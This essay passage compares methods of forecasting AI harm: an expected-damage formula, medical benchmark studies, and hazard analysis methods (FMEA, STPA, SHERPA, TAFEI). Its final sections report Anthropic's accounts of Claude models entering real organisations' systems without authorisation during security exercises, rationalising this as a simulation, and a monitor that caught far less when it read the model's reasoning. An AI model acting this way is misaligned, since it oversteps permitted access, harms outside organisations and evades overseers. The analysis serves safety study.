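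expected harm = uses × error rate × exposure × chance that nobody catches it × damage

Exposure is the share of errors that happen where they could do damage. Suppose an office assistant carries out a million tasks a month. It gives a wrong total in one task out of 100 and deletes the wrong folder in one out of 100,000.

| | Wrong total | Wrong folder deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per month | 10,000 | 10 |
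| Exposure | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that nobody catches it | 50% | 80% |
| Damage each time | $20 | $50,000 |
| Expected damage per month | $10,000 | $200,000 |

Wrong totals are a thousand times as common as folder deletions but do a twentieth of the damage. If the company then backs up 99% of its folders, exposure to deletions falls to 1% and their expected damage falls to $4,000, which is less than that of the wrong totals. The model hasn't changed, so no theory of why it deletes folders could have predicted this change in expected damage.

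### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Language models score well on medical exams, which gives hospitals a reason to try them. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether these scores come from reasoning or from recognising familiar patterns of question and answer. A model that relies on patterns should fail on patients who don't fit them.

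The researchers took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer to 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, reasoning step by step. The clinical facts were the same in both versions, so a model that worked out the original answer should have chosen the replacement in the altered version.

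| Model | Net loss of correct answers, out of 68 | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 11 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, while Llama fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. Bedi and colleagues' text and table are inconsistent about the three models in the middle. The table implies losses of 18 percentage points for Claude, 23 for Gemini and 25 for GPT-4o. A press summary, Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, matches the text.

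The drops are large, but they don't prove that the models were matching patterns. To choose "None of the other answers", a test-taker has to reject every other option, which is probably harder for people too, and the study had no human comparison group. The training-task theory would also predict a drop, because that option is presumably rarely the right one in exam text. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

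The hypothesis came partly from errors the team had already seen. Bedi told PsyPost that most models had struggled with administrative work and clinical decisions in an earlier set of 35 benchmarks, and that the researchers suspected pattern-matching alone could not solve these tasks. The altered questions were still a fair test of this, because the models' accuracy could have held up on them.

Other researchers have used doctors' biases to predict how models will fail. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall et al., 2024) added a misleading cue to 1,273 exam questions, such as a mention of a recent patient with similar symptoms and a different disease. These cues affected GPT-4 fairly little but made Llama 2 70B much less accurate. The researchers could therefore use a human bias to design a useful test, but they could not predict from it which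 models would fail.

### Whether the altered questions forecast clinical errors

Evidence from more realistic tasks also suggests that exam scores overstate the models' abilities. HealthDay (2026) reported that Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 written cases presented in stages. The models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at differential diagnosis, which means listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms. That weakness could matter in a clinic because a doctor who never considers a disease may not order the test for it. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) also cites a large study in which models performed poorly at making recommendations for real emergency-room encounters.

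The most informative comparison is between models working alone and people using them. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group whose members used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always pick out the right suggestion from the model's reply.

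Bedi and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect this. It concerns how a model handles a complete description of a case, whereas many of the problems arose in the interaction between the user and the model. A developer who had fixed every failure on the altered questions could still have released a chatbot that left users no better informed. The theory predicted that models would do worse away from familiar exam questions, but anyone who assumed that test scores are too optimistic would have predicted the same. Nobody has yet shown that a model's drop in score on the altered questions predicts how often it will mislead patients.

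### Starting from the harm

Engineers often work in the opposite direction. In hazard analysis, they start with the losses they want to avoid, or with the steps of a process, and work out how the whole system could become dangerous.

One of the older methods is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the steps of a process and the ways each could fail. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* gives examples from lung radiotherapy at a British centre. Failing to take the images used to check a patient's position scored 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A delay because no clinician was available to outline the treatment area scored 3 × 4 × 1 = 12.

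The scores correspond roughly to damage, error rate and the chance that nobody catches the error. But they are ranks, not measurements, so multiplying them can mislead. A failure that could kill a patient (10), almost never happens (1) and is moderately hard to detect (4) would score only 40, below the missing images.

The method has a mixed record. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared hospital teams' predictions about two antibiotics with 22 incidents that staff had reported. The teams had predicted the type of incident in 13 of the 22 cases (59%), but their frequency scores had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. The radiotherapy team predicted 25 of 38 incidents (66%). These figures depend on what staff choose to report, and they leave out predicted failures that never happened.

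Seven of the nine antibiotic incidents that the teams missed were omitted doses. The danger of omitting an action is easy to overlook. Another method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), requires analysts to consider it for every action.

### An AI agent and a late shutdown

FMEA starts with a part or step that fails. With STPA, analysts also look for cases where every part works as intended but the parts interact badly. They define a hazard as a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a company whose staff use an AI agent for research. The agent can read confidential code and browse the web, and the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent.

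The analysis has four stages:

1. **Identify losses and hazards.** One loss is the unauthorised release of the company's research. One hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Reversing the hazard gives a rule for the system, which is that the agent must not send such data.
2. **Map who controls what.** The map shows people, teams and software, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. One team, for instance, can shut the agent down.
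3. **Ask how each command could be unsafe.** The team might fail to shut the agent down during a leak, shut it down when nothing is wrong, act too late or keep it off for too long.
4. **Explain how that could happen.** For a late shutdown, an analyst might suggest that the alarm went to somebody who was off duty, that the team had grown used to false alarms, or that nobody knew who could give the order.

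A late shutdown would be dangerous whether the agent was scheming, confused or following a bad instruction. The analyst can therefore find this weakness without a theory of why the agent misbehaves. But the analysis doesn't estimate how likely the agent is to try to leak anything, so it can't replace a forecast of the model's behaviour.

Mylius concludes that STPA can reveal causes that a less structured discussion might miss. The paper demonstrates the method on a single scenario and doesn't compare the results with real incidents. It also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing system. Finding them at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", but this judgement was made in hindsight. When researchers tested STPA against two similar methods, it identified the most risks, but all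 three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity.

### How well analysts predict human mistakes

Researchers in ergonomics, the study of how people work with equipment, have a longer record of checking such predictions. They start from a theory of how people use a device, predict the mistakes users will make, and count how many of those mistakes occur.

In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), an analyst breaks a task into small steps and sorts them into types, such as actions, checks and choices. Each type has a list of possible errors, such as pressing a button too late, pressing the wrong one or forgetting to press it. The analyst keeps the errors that seem credible, then records the consequences of each and whether the user could recover.

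Task Analysis For Error Identification (TAFEI) relies more on a description of the device. It is based on the assumption that users choose each action by comparing what the device displays with what they want to achieve. The analyst maps every state the device can be in, then marks as a predicted error each possible change of state that doesn't help the user.

In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber compared 36 students who used TAFEI with 36 who had only general training about human error. The students predicted the errors people would make when buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine, and the researchers checked the predictions against 75 real purchases. The table also includes two tests of SHERPA, one by Stanton and Stevenage (1998) and one in aircraft cockpits. The hit rate is the share of observed errors that analysts predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of possible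 but unobserved errors that they predicted.

| Analysts and method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students, general training only | 25% | Not given |
| Students, TAFEI, first attempt | 39% | About 3% |
| Students, TAFEI, with practice | 49% | About 3% |
| Novices, SHERPA (1998) | About 70% | About 20% |
| Single engineers, SHERPA, cockpit (two attempts each) | 29% to 94% | 10% to 43% |
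| Eight engineers pooled, SHERPA, cockpit | 91% | 2% |

The 70% is implied by the published validity scores, which were between 0.73 and 0.76. Researchers calculate them as

validity = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

For yes-or-no predictions like these, the score is identical to AUROC.

The vending-machine experiment included a comparison with people who made predictions without the method, which many tests of AI forecasts lack. TAFEI clearly helped, although the students still missed more than half of the errors. They improved with practice, but they analysed the same machine each time and had seen which errors occurred, so they probably remembered some of the errors they later "predicted". Stanton and Baber give the number of observed error types as 11 in one place and 9 in another. With 9, the three hit rates would be 31%, 48% and 60%.

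Experts did better on a ticket machine in the London Underground. Stanton and Baber's *Error by design* reports that an analyst using SHERPA predicted 12 types of error, and 9 of them occurred in a sample of more than 300 purchases. TAFEI led to 10 predictions, all of which were correct. However, only two analysts took part.

### Errors in the cockpit

*Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, by Harris, Stanton and colleagues, tested the method in a setting where mistakes can be fatal. Eight engineering graduates predicted the errors pilots would make during an automatic landing. The researchers then surveyed 46 pilots, who reported 57 types of error that they had made or knew other pilots had made. The graduates' pooled predictions covered 52 of the 57, with four false alarms.

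That result is probably inflated, because the researchers wrote most of the survey from the same breakdown of the task that they gave to the graduates, which made the predictions and the reported errors likely to match. The pooled figures are also hard to reconcile with the individual ones. Combining several lists should combine their false alarms, yet every graduate had at least 27 and the pool had only four. The two sets of figures use different totals, and Harris and colleagues don't explain why.

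Other studies give some support to pooling. Dallat and Salmon's *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* found that individuals performed poorly with another hazard-analysis method, but that combining their work greatly improved the results. Stanton and colleagues later compared four methods for predicting pilots' errors. Combining analysts and methods gave more accurate predictions than three of the methods used alone, but the fourth method alone was the most accurate.

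The cockpit survey also shows that a common error may rarely lead to an accident. Of the pilots who replied, 78% had at some time turned the heading knob when they meant to change the speed. In the example analysis, this error could take the aircraft off its approach path, and its criticality was rated high. But the pilot could correct it immediately. Serious accidents occurred about once per million departures in that period, so pilots must nearly always have caught the mistake in time.

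Severe errors that are also rare are a problem for this scoring method. A correct prediction of a mistake that happens once in 10,000 purchases will almost certainly be scored as a false alarm in a study of 75. By the 3/n rule, even if the error never occurs in 75 purchases, its true rate could still be as high as about 4%. Dallat and Salmon asked experts to review the false alarms in their study and found that some may have been credible risks. A low false-alarm rate is desirable for everyday mistakes, but analysts who aim for one could discard the predictions that matter most.

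These results may not carry over to AI agents. A vending machine has few states, and psychologists have studied the habits of its users for decades. Stanton and Baber doubt that a novice could analyse a complex system well, even a conventional one. There is no complete list of states for an agent with web access, and researchers have no list of its typical errors that has been tested as thoroughly as the lists of human errors.

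### Security exercises that reached real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They ran without the released versions' security safeguards, as is usual in such exercises.

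The environment was clearly one cause. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened had the exercises been isolated from the internet, and TechSpot links the open connection to a misunderstanding involving Anthropic. A review also found that a model had entered a real system in only six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

The models' own disposition was another cause. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic changed its view after rerunning parts of the exercises with altered evidence. It now describes two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (continuing with a task even when this could do harm).

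Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong signs that it wasn't. Clearer signs had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that it had no permission.

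A separate incident is good evidence that the configuration error was not essential. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model again took unauthorised actions.

### Which methods could have foreseen the incidents

Hazard analysis would have been the natural way to foresee the open connection, and it needs no theory of language models. An analyst using STPA would start from an obvious rule, such as "The exercise must not reach real systems", and then ask who closes the connection, how that person would learn that it was open, and who watches a run that lasts 10 hours or more. I say this in hindsight, but Mylius had pointed out in 2025 that leading AI companies did not describe any structured method of this kind in detail.

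Better feedback could also have given a warning. One of the four incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not find it until August, after disclosing the other three.

A forecaster would have needed a theory of training to foresee the disposition. The CoinRun agent learned to go right because the coin was always on the right. Similarly, many of Claude's training tasks took place in simulations, so a model that assumed it was in one was usually correct and did no real damage. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards assuming they were in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation, in some cases because a flawed task had no proper solution. Someone who knew the CoinRun result could have predicted trouble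 when a real system looked like an exercise.

That explanation came after the incidents, and it is incomplete. Such excuses became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause. It did find less biased reasoning after extra training on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. Anthropic had tried early versions of these tasks on Mythos 5 but didn't use them to train the released model, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Its tests at the time showed only a small difference between the models trained with and without the tasks, and Anthropic now considers the decision a mistake.

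Anthropic had found and reported milder forms of both faults through ordinary testing of earlier models, but its audits before release did not reveal how severe the faults could become. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Replaying past conversations would probably have missed the problem too, unless the sample happened to include the undiscovered run from January.

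Anthropic has since built the missing test. In it, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures don't forecast harm, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test gives a rough error rate for one dangerous situation, but Anthropic doesn't know how often the same conditions arise in real use.

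The chance of catching the error can't be estimated separately either. Anthropic checked whether a monitor, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly claimed that nothing was real, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A developer who multiplied Mythos 5's error rate by the monitor's usual miss rate would have underestimated the danger, because the reasoning that led to the harmful actions also made the monitor less likely to flag them.
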